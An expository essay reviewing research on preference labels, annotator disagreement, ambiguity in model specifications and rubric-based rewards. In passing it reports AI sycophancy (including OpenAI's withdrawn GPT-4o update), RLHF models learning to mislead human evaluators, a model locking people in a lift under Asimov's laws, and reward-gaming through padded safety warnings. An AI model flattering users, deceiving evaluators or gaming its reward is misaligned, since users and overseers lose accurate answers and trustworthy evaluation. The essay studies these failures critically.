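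These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes, but that nearly follows from the definition. Still, it's hard to see how someone applying a stable standard could rate the same greeting both 10 and 100.

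PluriHarms compared each person's ratings of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. But these two requests may not have been equivalent, since annotators on average rated the one that explicitly mentioned ignoring alarms almost 15 points more harmful than the other. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

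The most striking claim is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different test of consistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five rated prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_a(t)\big]}$$

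The ratio divides the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the average variance of equally large random samples of all her ratings. A ratio near 1 means her ratings vary about as much within a theme as across all themes. The researchers split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five from one half or from the whole group, and compared the majority verdicts on whether each prompt scored above 50.

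This filter assumes that prompts on the same theme deserve similar ratings. Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a question about helplines to a request for instructions. One annotator treats the whole subject as off limits and rates them 90, 90, 85, 95 and 90. Another reads each one closely and gives 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95. The variances are 10 and 1,170. If random samples of either person's ratings have a variance of 900, the ratios are 0.01 and 1.3. The filter would discard the second annotator, even if she would give the same ratings next month.

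The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements are biased towards permissiveness. The difference could also arise because people who condemn whole subjects give higher ratings and vary less within a theme. The permissive annotators may have had settled views that depended on the details of each prompt.

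The headline numbers also seem too high. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts flipped when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the panel, and 11 flipped when they used only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips is about 11%. The published figure seems to add the two counts, which gives 28, or 18.7%, even though they come from opposite filters. Some flips would presumably occur with any change of panel, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many. Ghafouri and colleagues also write that filtering shifts the average rating by 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that.

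The repeated ratings in PRISM are still evidence that some labels don't express a preference. But other results suggest that most labels aren't noise. The average annotator's ratio was well below 1, so their ratings followed some pattern. *PluriHarms* reports that methods adapted to individual annotators predicted ratings significantly better than methods that assumed a consensus, which would be difficult if people were answering at random.

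Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter improves a reward model. Their practical advice is more convincing than the filter. They suggest that projects show each annotator 5–8% of items a second time, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeating items tests consistency directly, without assuming that different prompts deserve the same rating.

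### Mistakes, unclear instructions and different values

Even annotators with settled preferences disagree, and a developer needs to know why before responding. If an annotator picked the wrong answer about painkillers because she misread it, the project needs better checks. If the guideline doesn't say whether safety comes before convenience, the developer should rewrite the guideline. If annotators understand the guideline and the facts but weigh risks differently, more training or a clearer guideline will only hide the disagreement.

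Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate some of these causes statistically. In the simplest version of their model, every item $j$ has one true label $\mu_j$, and the label from annotator $i$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the error caused by a difficult or ambiguous item, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's lasting tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is what changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness. Suppose the painkiller answer deserves a 4, but its confident style misleads everyone into rating it 1 point too high. If this annotator is also generally 1 point too generous, and her bad mood lowers the rating by 1 point, she will give it a 5. Having her judge the same items repeatedly would reveal the effect of her mood, and comparing her ratings with other annotators' would reveal her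 generosity.

Under this formula, more labels can't separate $\mu_j$ from $\beta_j$, because both belong to the item. An answer that deserves a 4 but misleads every rater into scoring it 1 point too high gets the same ratings as one that deserves a 5. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as the medicine's leaflet.

Chew and colleagues also allow for a version in which each annotator has her own true label. In this version, a lasting difference between two people may mean that each is right by her own standards, whereas the first version would treat it as error. They offer a method for judging which version describes a task better, and test their model on a dataset in which several people labelled how one sentence relates to another. They found evidence for every component of the model. A statistical test can show that disagreement follows stable individual patterns, but it can't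 show that the minority is entitled to its view, since people can also hold stable misconceptions, for example about medicines.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to find the rule that each annotator follows. Their program describes conversations by features such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". It learns short rules from one person's labels, for example that a reply is unsafe if two particular features are both present, and compares these rules with those it learns from the experts' gold labels. To test the method, the researchers had a language model label the same texts twice, once as if weapons were safe and once as if drugs were safe. The learned rules correctly showed the difference.

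Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. The annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked replies as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. The researchers call this an operational failure, and it's a fairly clear example because these annotators answered a different question from the one they were asked.

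Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting a harmful statement, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The gold label for such replies was "safe". Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to ambiguity, since the instructions didn't cover such cases, and say that the annotators had a point. If the project had used the gold labels to screen people, as described in the previous section, it might have removed the annotators who noticed the gap in the instructions.

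The program also found differences between demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before asking about Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to call this unsafe. College-educated annotators objected to a chatbot suggesting tea for a cough, while those with less education accepted it. The researchers interpret such differences as signs of different values. The disagreement about tea could equally come from differences in medical knowledge, or in whether people consider suggesting tea to be medical advice.

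The method finds the rules, but people still have to decide whether each one reflects a mistake, a reading of an unclear instruction, or a value. Oesterling and colleagues admit that the last two are often hard to separate, because clarifying an instruction can mean choosing between values. For example, a guideline that chatbots must always correct false claims would be clear, but whoever wrote it would be siding with the Millennials.

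Developers can look for some of these problems before they produce any gold labels. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, break a classification scheme into yes-or-no questions and have several annotators answer each one. When at least one annotator answers yes for a sentence, the researchers check how many of the others agree. Frequent near-even splits mean people can't apply the question consistently. The researchers also count how often one sentence triggers categories that are supposed to be mutually exclusive.

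Rair and colleagues tested this on sentences from commercial documents, which experts wanted to sort by the kind of benefit to a buyer, such as efficiency, comfort or safety. Disagreement was concentrated in a few of the nine questions. Nearly half of the sentences that triggered any category triggered more than one. Annotators forced to pick one category for those sentences would disagree even if they read them the same way, because they would have to break the tie somehow. Annotators choosing the better painkiller answer may disagree for the same reason if one answer is safer and the other is more convenient. Rair and colleagues say that a split can come from either vague wording or a legitimate difference of opinion, and that their method doesn't determine which.

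### Labels that reward appearance

Tests of consistency and agreement miss errors that annotators share, such as a preference for answers that merely look good.

Length is the simplest example. A longer painkiller answer may contain a useful warning, so preferring it isn't always a mistake, but a reward model can detect length much more easily than usefulness. Singhal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that much of the improvement from RLHF in their experiments came from longer answers, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement.

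Flattery is a more serious problem. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. In a separate test, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's misconception to one that corrected it. If a user writes that cold remedies surely don't count towards the daily limit, an annotator who believes the same will find an answer that agrees both friendlier and more accurate.

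More recent experiments suggest that people still reward sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also rated those answers as higher in quality, which is the only one of these effects that a preference label would record.

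On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version praised and agreed with users so much that the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and their vague unease was better evidence than the many favourable ratings, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

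Annotators also can't penalise errors they don't notice. Suppose one painkiller answer is correct and the other confidently states the wrong dose. Annotators who notice the error always pick the correct answer, and 80% of those who don't notice pick the confident one. If 40% notice, the wrong answer wins 48% of comparisons, and the reward model scores the correct one slightly higher. If only 30% notice, the wrong answer wins 56%, and the reward model scores it about 0.24 higher. Collecting more labels would make that estimate more precise, but the wrong answer would still score higher.

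*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether training exploits such gaps. People had three to ten minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about a long text or programs the model had written. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points, and the share of incorrect programs they accepted rose by 18. The researchers could measure this only because they had known answers to the questions and tests for the programs.

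## How precisely can a standard be written down?

Suppose a guideline contains the rule "do not give medical advice", and a chatbot answers the painkiller question by repeating the maximum daily dose from the leaflet. Ten sensible people read the rule and the answer correctly but disagree about whether the answer complies. Six say it does, because repeating a leaflet only passes on information. Four say it doesn't, because telling someone with a headache how much she can take is what most people mean by advice.

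He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure this kind of ambiguity by the entropy of the verdicts. (The work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.) If $P(y)$ is the share of reasonable judges who reach verdict $y$ on a case, the ambiguity of the rule in that case is

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

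With two possible verdicts, the entropy $D$ is 0 bits when all the judges agree and 1 bit when they split evenly. The split of six to four gives 0.97 bits, which is nearly the maximum. Suppose the project rewrites the rule as "you may repeat what a leaflet says, but do not recommend a dose to a particular person", and the split becomes nine to one. $D$ then falls to 0.47 bits.

A judge counts as reasonable here if she relies on the text of the rule, has some logical ground for her reading, and doesn't contradict herself. The measure also depends on the case. For example, the original rule would have an entropy of 0 for an answer about a wine stain.

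### Two remedies from law

Legislatures and agencies can rewrite ambiguous legal rules, and courts follow conventions that limit how judges may read them. He and colleagues tested an automated version of each remedy.

Researchers took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models and turned each into a rule beginning "Your response must". Five openly available models then judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in over 85% of them.

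Part of the disagreement may come from converting the principles into absolute requirements. Anthropic wrote them for choosing between two answers. An absolute requirement also applies to replies that have nothing to do with it, so a judge has to decide, for example, whether a soup recipe fails because it doesn't mention humanity.

To limit interpretation, He and colleagues wrote 12 reading strategies based on legal conventions and told all the models to read a rule using the same one. A narrow strategy follows the wording, as textualist judges do. For the painkiller rule, that means asking whether people normally call a figure from a leaflet "advice". A broad strategy follows the rule's purpose, which here is presumably to stop people from harming themselves because they trusted a chatbot.

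The models disagreed most, or nearly so, about the five most divisive rules when they had no strategy. How much a strategy reduced disagreement depended on the rule, and only a few strategies reduced it for the rule about humanity's benefit. Without a strategy, the models mostly read rules broadly. He and colleagues describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. After hearing about a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

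Giving judges the same strategy for interpreting a standard can make them agree. But narrow and broad readings sometimes lead to opposite verdicts, so whoever picks the strategy decides part of the standard.

For the second remedy, one model judged each case 12 times, once with each strategy. Another model proposed new wordings, and a program looked for those that lowered the entropy on difficult cases, where at least four of the 12 readings differed from the rest. In one version of the method, the program also penalised wordings that changed too many letters. These are three of the five rules they rewrote, slightly shortened, with their average entropy over 5,000 new conversations:

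| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| Discourage and oppose torture | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone torture | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy | 0.345 | Do not infringe upon anyone's privacy | 0.096 |

The original rule about torture requires replies to oppose it, while the revision only forbids promoting it. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it clearly satisfies the revision. Much of the new agreement may therefore arise because most replies now satisfy the rule without mentioning torture at all. (The paper's discussion describes this change in the opposite direction from its list of rules.) He and colleagues asked seven people to compare the old and new wordings, and kept revisions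 in which most of them saw no substantial change of meaning. This is some reassurance, but readers can easily miss a difference that decides thousands of cases.

Low entropy also doesn't show that the judges' verdicts are right. A rule that every answer must contain the letter "e" would have almost no entropy, but it would be useless as a standard. He and colleagues accept that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author intended, and that lawmakers sometimes leave a rule open on purpose so it can adapt to new circumstances. Their judges were all models, and one model produced all 12 readings used for rewriting.

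### Unsure judges and judges who disagree

A judge who thinks a rule doesn't settle a case still has to say yes or no, so a split verdict can hide two different problems. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a measure that separates them. Each judge answers two questions: whether the rule permits the case, and whether it prohibits it. Her score $x_k$ is 1 if she thinks the rule permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 if she thinks the reverse, and 0.5 if she gives the same answer to both questions. With $\ell$ judges, an average score of $\bar{x}$ and a variance of $s^2$ between judges, the ambiguity is

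$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) = \frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k} x_k(1-x_k) + 4s^2$$

The first term on the right measures how unsure the individual judges are, and the second how much they disagree with each other.

Suppose ten judges all think that the rule "do not give medical advice" neither permits nor prohibits asking the user about other medicines. Every score is 0.5, so the total is 1, all from the first term. If five judges instead think the rule clearly permits the question and five think it clearly prohibits it, the total is again 1, but all from the second term. Resolving the first case takes a rule that covers the question, while resolving the second takes someone to choose between two readings. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which extra context reduced individual uncertainty and discussion reduced disagreement, but using a single remedy for both problems tended to improve one and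 worsen the other.

Dong and colleagues tested their measure of ambiguity on 20 university speech policies, from platitudes about a welcoming environment to a text modelled on the legal test for incitement. For each policy, 30 Americans, split evenly among Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged 20 real campus controversies. The researchers then had a language model play a range of judges. The ambiguity scores from these simulated judges correlated moderately (0.48) with those from real people. The test covered only one subject.

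Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much worse. On another set of policies, which the researchers wrote to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, the model's ratings were almost the reverse of the intended order. Someone rereading a guideline they wrote might make the same mistake, so trying the rules on difficult cases seems a better test than checking whether they sound clear.

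Vague wording may not even help people with different views agree on a guideline. Dong and colleagues found that in four online public consultations, more ambiguous proposals were no better at winning support from both sides. In a separate experiment on political statements, people were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous ones, while the share who disagreed changed little. Both results are correlational and rely on ambiguity scores from simulated judges.

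### Three judges and one specification

A single rule is easier to apply than a long document whose principles can conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts automatically. It started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models wrote a user request for each pair that forced a trade-off between the two values, and also rewrote each request so that the user leaned towards one value or the other. In one example, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

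After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, each answered by 12 models from four companies. For each request, another model wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and used it to score the 12 answers. The spread of these scores showed how much the models disagreed. In a varied subset of 300,000 requests, most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

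Zhang and colleagues then gave three models OpenAI's *Model Spec* and asked whether answers by OpenAI's own models complied with it. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or unclear, o3 35.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. On average, any two of the three models gave the same verdict 72% of the time.

That number sounds better than it is, because judges who flag answers at random will also agree quite often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

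$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The three judges flagged 40% of answers on average. Two judges who each flag a random 40% will both flag an answer 16% of the time and both pass it 36% of the time, so $P_e$ is 0.52. Kappa is then $(0.72-0.52)/(1-0.52)$, or about 0.42, the value that Zhang and colleagues report. The judges' agreement was therefore 42% of the way from chance to perfect, a level researchers usually call moderate.

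Some of the disputes resemble legal ones. A parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and OpenAI's model wrote one. o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude rated it a violation of the requirement to be factual because it left out established theories. In another case, o3 faulted an explanation of how banks assess loans for lacking the disclaimer that the section on regulated advice requires, while Claude accepted it as an educational example. The painkiller answer could easily cause the same dispute.

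Other problems come from the document itself. When a request has both a dangerous and a legitimate use, helping may break a safety principle, and refusing may break the instruction to assume the user means well. All five OpenAI models' answers failed the check on 5.1% of the requests that divided the models most, and on 1.1% of random requests. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five different answers all fail, the fault probably lies in the specification. This is plausible, but judges might also be stricter with difficult requests.

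The specification sometimes gave no basis for ranking answers that complied with it. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed every answer. A document that only separates acceptable from unacceptable answers can't be used to label which of two acceptable answers is better.

All these requests were designed to be difficult, so a kappa of 0.42 doesn't show how well the judges would agree on everyday conversations. Some of the conflicts may also come from older wording, since OpenAI released another revised edition of the document in October 2025, the month the study appeared.

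### Turning criteria into a score

A rubric avoids some of these problems by listing criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Teachers have long marked essays this way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions of quality, from atomic ones, which consist of yes-or-no questions. Some rubrics apply to the final answer, and others apply to each step of the reasoning so that a model gets no credit for reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning.

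Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. The model that wrote a rubric usually saw a reference answer, and produced between 7 and 20 criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. A second model judged whether an answer met each criterion. With $c_j = 1$ if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ for the criterion's weight, the score is

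$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A short rubric for the painkiller question might work like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer with a figure | Answer that asks about other medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct maximum daily dose | 1.0 | Yes | No |
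| Asks or warns about other medicines with the same drug | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| States how long to wait between doses | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Avoids encouraging more than the leaflet allows | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Is easy to follow | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.74** | **0.56** |

The answer with a figure scores higher, even though the rubric's writer marked the warning about other medicines as essential. She would have to raise that criterion's weight above 1.7 to reverse the order. Each criterion looks sensible on its own, so she might not notice the problem until she had scored some answers.

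The rubric also has the advantage over a preference label that training can aim for something better than either of these answers, because an answer that gives the figure and warns about other medicines would score 1. In Gunjal and colleagues' training, a model wrote 16 answers to each question, the judging model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

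They tested the trained models partly on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge rates each answer against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model that saw no reference answer | 32.0% |
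| Rubric by a physician | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone, and a rubric written from a reference answer helped more. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method did significantly better than scoring against a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points. Rubric training also has an advantage on HealthBench, because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the best rubric method beat the plain 1-to-10 rating by a relative 7%.

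In that best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so the judge, rather than the weighted formula, determined how much each criterion counted. With the formula, a developer can see exactly where a score comes from, but Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle.

Newer work goes further in this direction. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, both theory and experiments suggest that checklists of separately verifiable items consistently do better than reward models that give only an overall score. The survey also cites evidence that fixed rubrics approximate complicated rewards poorly, and describes methods that revise the criteria as the model improves (the next section covers revising rubrics after seeing outputs).

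### How rubrics fail

In 2026, researchers at the data company Snorkel AI published a catalogue of rubric defects. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, derived it from experts' criticisms of 85 rubrics. The latest version has nine defects, all of which could occur in a rubric for the painkiller question:

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
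| Subjective | "The answer is responsible", with no explanation of what that means |
| Ungrounded | "The dose is correct", when the judge has no leaflet |
| Bundled | Ten points for an answer that is "correct, clear and complete" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about other medicines |
| Rigid | The maximum dose must be in the first sentence |
| Redundant | Separate points for "easy to read" and "clearly written" |
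| Misaligned | Points for explaining how painkillers work, which the user didn't ask |
| Easily gamed | One point for every safety warning |
| Badly weighted | More points for formatting than for the dose |

Making a criterion less subjective can make it too rigid. For example, an author might replace "is easy to follow" with "has at most three sentences". Every judge will now agree, but a good answer with four sentences loses the point. The new criterion has almost no ambiguity by He and colleagues' entropy measure, which can help find subjective criteria but not rigid or misaligned ones.

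An easily gamed criterion matters more in training than in marking. A person who writes one answer may never think of adding 20 warnings to collect 20 points. A reinforcement learning algorithm tries many answers, so it may well produce one that does this. Redundant criteria have a similar but milder effect, because they reward one quality twice.

Aich and colleagues inserted defects into 60 rubrics written by human experts, then tried to identify the defects from 17 automatic measurements. With eight possible defects, a simple statistical classifier identified the right one 75% of the time. A leading language model that read the rubrics directly was right 56.7% of the time, and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. The classifier had an advantage because it used the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. A project with a new rubric has no such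 original, and Aich and colleagues say it would need typical values from many rubrics instead.

They also reported defects in the experts' own work. Of the 48 rubrics whose weights they could compare with a panel's ranking, ten tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential. The panel's judgments came from a language model rather than people. For each task, the model invented five expert characters, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for one about emergency heart care, and judged each criterion in their place. The result therefore shows that some experts and a model disagree about what is important, but not which of them is wrong.

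Another measurement, which depends less on whether the ranking is right, is how much of the total score an answer can keep if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. In the painkiller rubric, the answer with a figure does this and keeps 74%. In the experts' rubrics, most of which were much longer, an answer that failed the lowest-weighted essential criterion kept 95% on average. Adding up points always lets the criteria an answer meets partly compensate for one it fails. A developer who considers a missing warning unacceptable could instead give any answer without it a total score of zero, but Aich and colleagues didn't study such rules.

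### Does more detail give better data?

The gains from rubrics suggest that detailed criteria help, but *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025), by a different group from the one that measured entropy, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A large language model scored answers from 0 to 9 under six sets of instructions. The researchers turned the scores into preference labels, trained a smaller model on each set of labels, and averaged its results on five benchmarks. Before this training, the smaller model averaged 34.03.

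| How the annotating model scored answers | Average after training |
|---|---|
| One at a time, short instructions | 43.45 |
| Two together, short instructions | 41.47 |
| Two together, general guidelines and explanations | 41.23 |
| Two together, fine-grained guidelines and explanations | 40.33 |

*AIR* recommends simple scoring over detailed guidelines, and emphasises the 3.12-point gap between the first and last rows. But nearly 2 points of that gap come from judging two answers together instead of one at a time. Replacing general guidelines with fine-grained ones lowered the score by only 0.9 points. Results fell on three benchmarks, rose on one, and barely changed on the fifth. Scoring one answer at a time worked better, but nobody tested it with fine-grained guidelines.

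The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Rubrics also improved small judging models most, while *AIR* used a fairly large one. Detail may help when it gives the judge information it would otherwise lack or miss, such as the correct dose, and do harm when it only divides up a judgement the judge could already make well. This could explain both results, but no experiment has tested it directly, and the studies also differed in their subjects, training methods and benchmarks.

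Models did all the annotation in *AIR* and also wrote the fine-grained guidelines. *AIR* recommends relying on a model's "innate judgment", but that judgment comes from earlier training, which probably included many examples of what developers consider a good answer. A new contractor hasn't had that training and may need the guideline more, though she may also get tired of a long one or remember only part of it. To test whether detailed guidelines help contractors, a project could randomly give some of them short instructions and others detailed ones for the same answers, then compare their labels with verified facts.

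Even a perfect guideline would remove only some disagreements. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) point out that annotators can disagree because the text they are judging is ambiguous, as well as because instructions are unclear or annotators differ. If a user asks how many more painkillers she can take, she might mean right now or over the rest of the day, and a correct answer to one question could be dangerous as an answer to the other. A longer guideline could tell annotators which meaning to assume, but only the user knows which one she meant.

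## Can the standard be fixed before the data is seen?

Someone who writes a guideline in advance has to imagine the outputs people will judge with it. The weights in the previous section's painkiller rubric put the wrong answer first, and its author would have had to score some answers to notice. If problems like this are common, a project can't simply finish its standard before collecting labels.

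### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) watched nine people work out their criteria for a language model's outputs. They recruited the participants through Twitter, and all had experience building products or company systems on language models. For each of 100 tweets, the model had to name up to three well-known people or things and describe each in a sentence, without treating hashtags as names. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic pass-or-fail checks for these outputs, and they thought aloud as they worked.

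They used EvalGen, a program the researchers had built. A language model suggests criteria in plain language, and the user can edit them, delete them or add her own. EvalGen then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as computer code or as a question for another language model. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen picks the version of each check that best matches her marks.

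Seven participants started with criteria, and two started by grading outputs. Both groups needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes in participants' criteria "criteria drift".

Drift sometimes adds a criterion. Five of the nine participants wanted a new one after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected. Drift can also change what an existing criterion means. Two participants at first failed any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and was no longer sure what the rule against hashtags was supposed to exclude, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see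 it."

Participants didn't always act on their new views. One twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. The program then treated both bad grades as evidence of what the participant wanted.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before people judge outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people and one short session. Most participants also worked on a task someone else had chosen, so they had little reason to hold settled views about names in tweets. A developer might have clearer criteria for her own product.

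Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to the model's outputs, and a different model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare this to the way new court cases keep raising questions about what a law means. They also cite research on teachers, who often update their marking schemes as they discover which errors students make.

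### Discovery or overfitting?

An annotator who changes her criteria may have learned something. If she reads an answer about painkillers that warns about cold remedies, she may realise that every good answer to that question should include the warning. But she may also just get used to what she sees. If all the answers open with a cheerful greeting, she might start to expect one.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's criteria before and after they saw outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten lay people who had received dietary advice or tutoring. Each read three questions for a chatbot and wrote criteria for a good answer, which took about ten minutes per question. They then read three answers to each question and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models did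 the same.

The experts could say a lot before seeing any answers. For a question about breakfast, dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of protein. People with relevant training can evidently fix part of a standard from the question alone, which counts against the strongest reading of Shankar and colleagues' claim.

After reading the answers, both experts and lay people added criteria about what was missing or wrong. One dietitian had already listed some diets that a chatbot shouldn't recommend for weight loss. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, she added those to the list. Her new criterion looks like a discovery, or at least an application of a view she already held.

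Other additions look more like imitation. After reading an answer that began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should give their verdict right away. Before seeing the answers, neither the dietitians nor the teachers had written any criteria about visual formatting. Afterward, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 and the teachers 1.8. The language models copied more directly. In a task about giving a student hints, the answers multiplied both sides of an equation by 4, and one model added the criterion that a response should identify this as the next step.

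Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a trained model fits its examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They leave open how much of the drift was like this. A good layout helps readers, so an expert who thinks of layout only when she sees a good one hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

One way to find out would be to show two groups of experts different answers to the same question, then ask each group whether it accepts the other's new criteria. A dietitian who never saw the paleo answer could still agree that the diet doesn't belong in a good answer. If she rejected a criterion that the other group considered obvious, that criterion would probably reflect the examples the other group saw. The study doesn't allow this comparison because everyone who worked on a question saw the same three answers. It also didn't test whether the revised criteria led to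 better judgements.

### Writing a rubric from the outputs

Some methods deliberately look for criteria in the outputs. They need an extra check, because otherwise the rubric might only describe the outputs it came from.

In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria by comparing several attempts at one task. In their invented example, a user wants a Total column in one sheet of a workbook and no changes to the other sheets. The rubric requires a column with that label, correct sums, and no modifications elsewhere. One attempt fills the column with formulas, and another pastes in the same numbers as constants. Both get full marks, although the pasted totals will be wrong as soon as somebody corrects a sales figure. A third attempt uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet, and the rubric doesn't settle whether this counts as a modification.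 Both problems would be easy to miss when reading only the rubric.

RubricCraft automates this comparison with language models. They attempt the task, grade the attempts against the rubric, and look for differences that no criterion covers. They also look for criteria that good attempts fail, criteria that a judge can't decide from the evidence, and criteria that give every attempt the same verdict. A model then repairs the rubric, and the process repeats.

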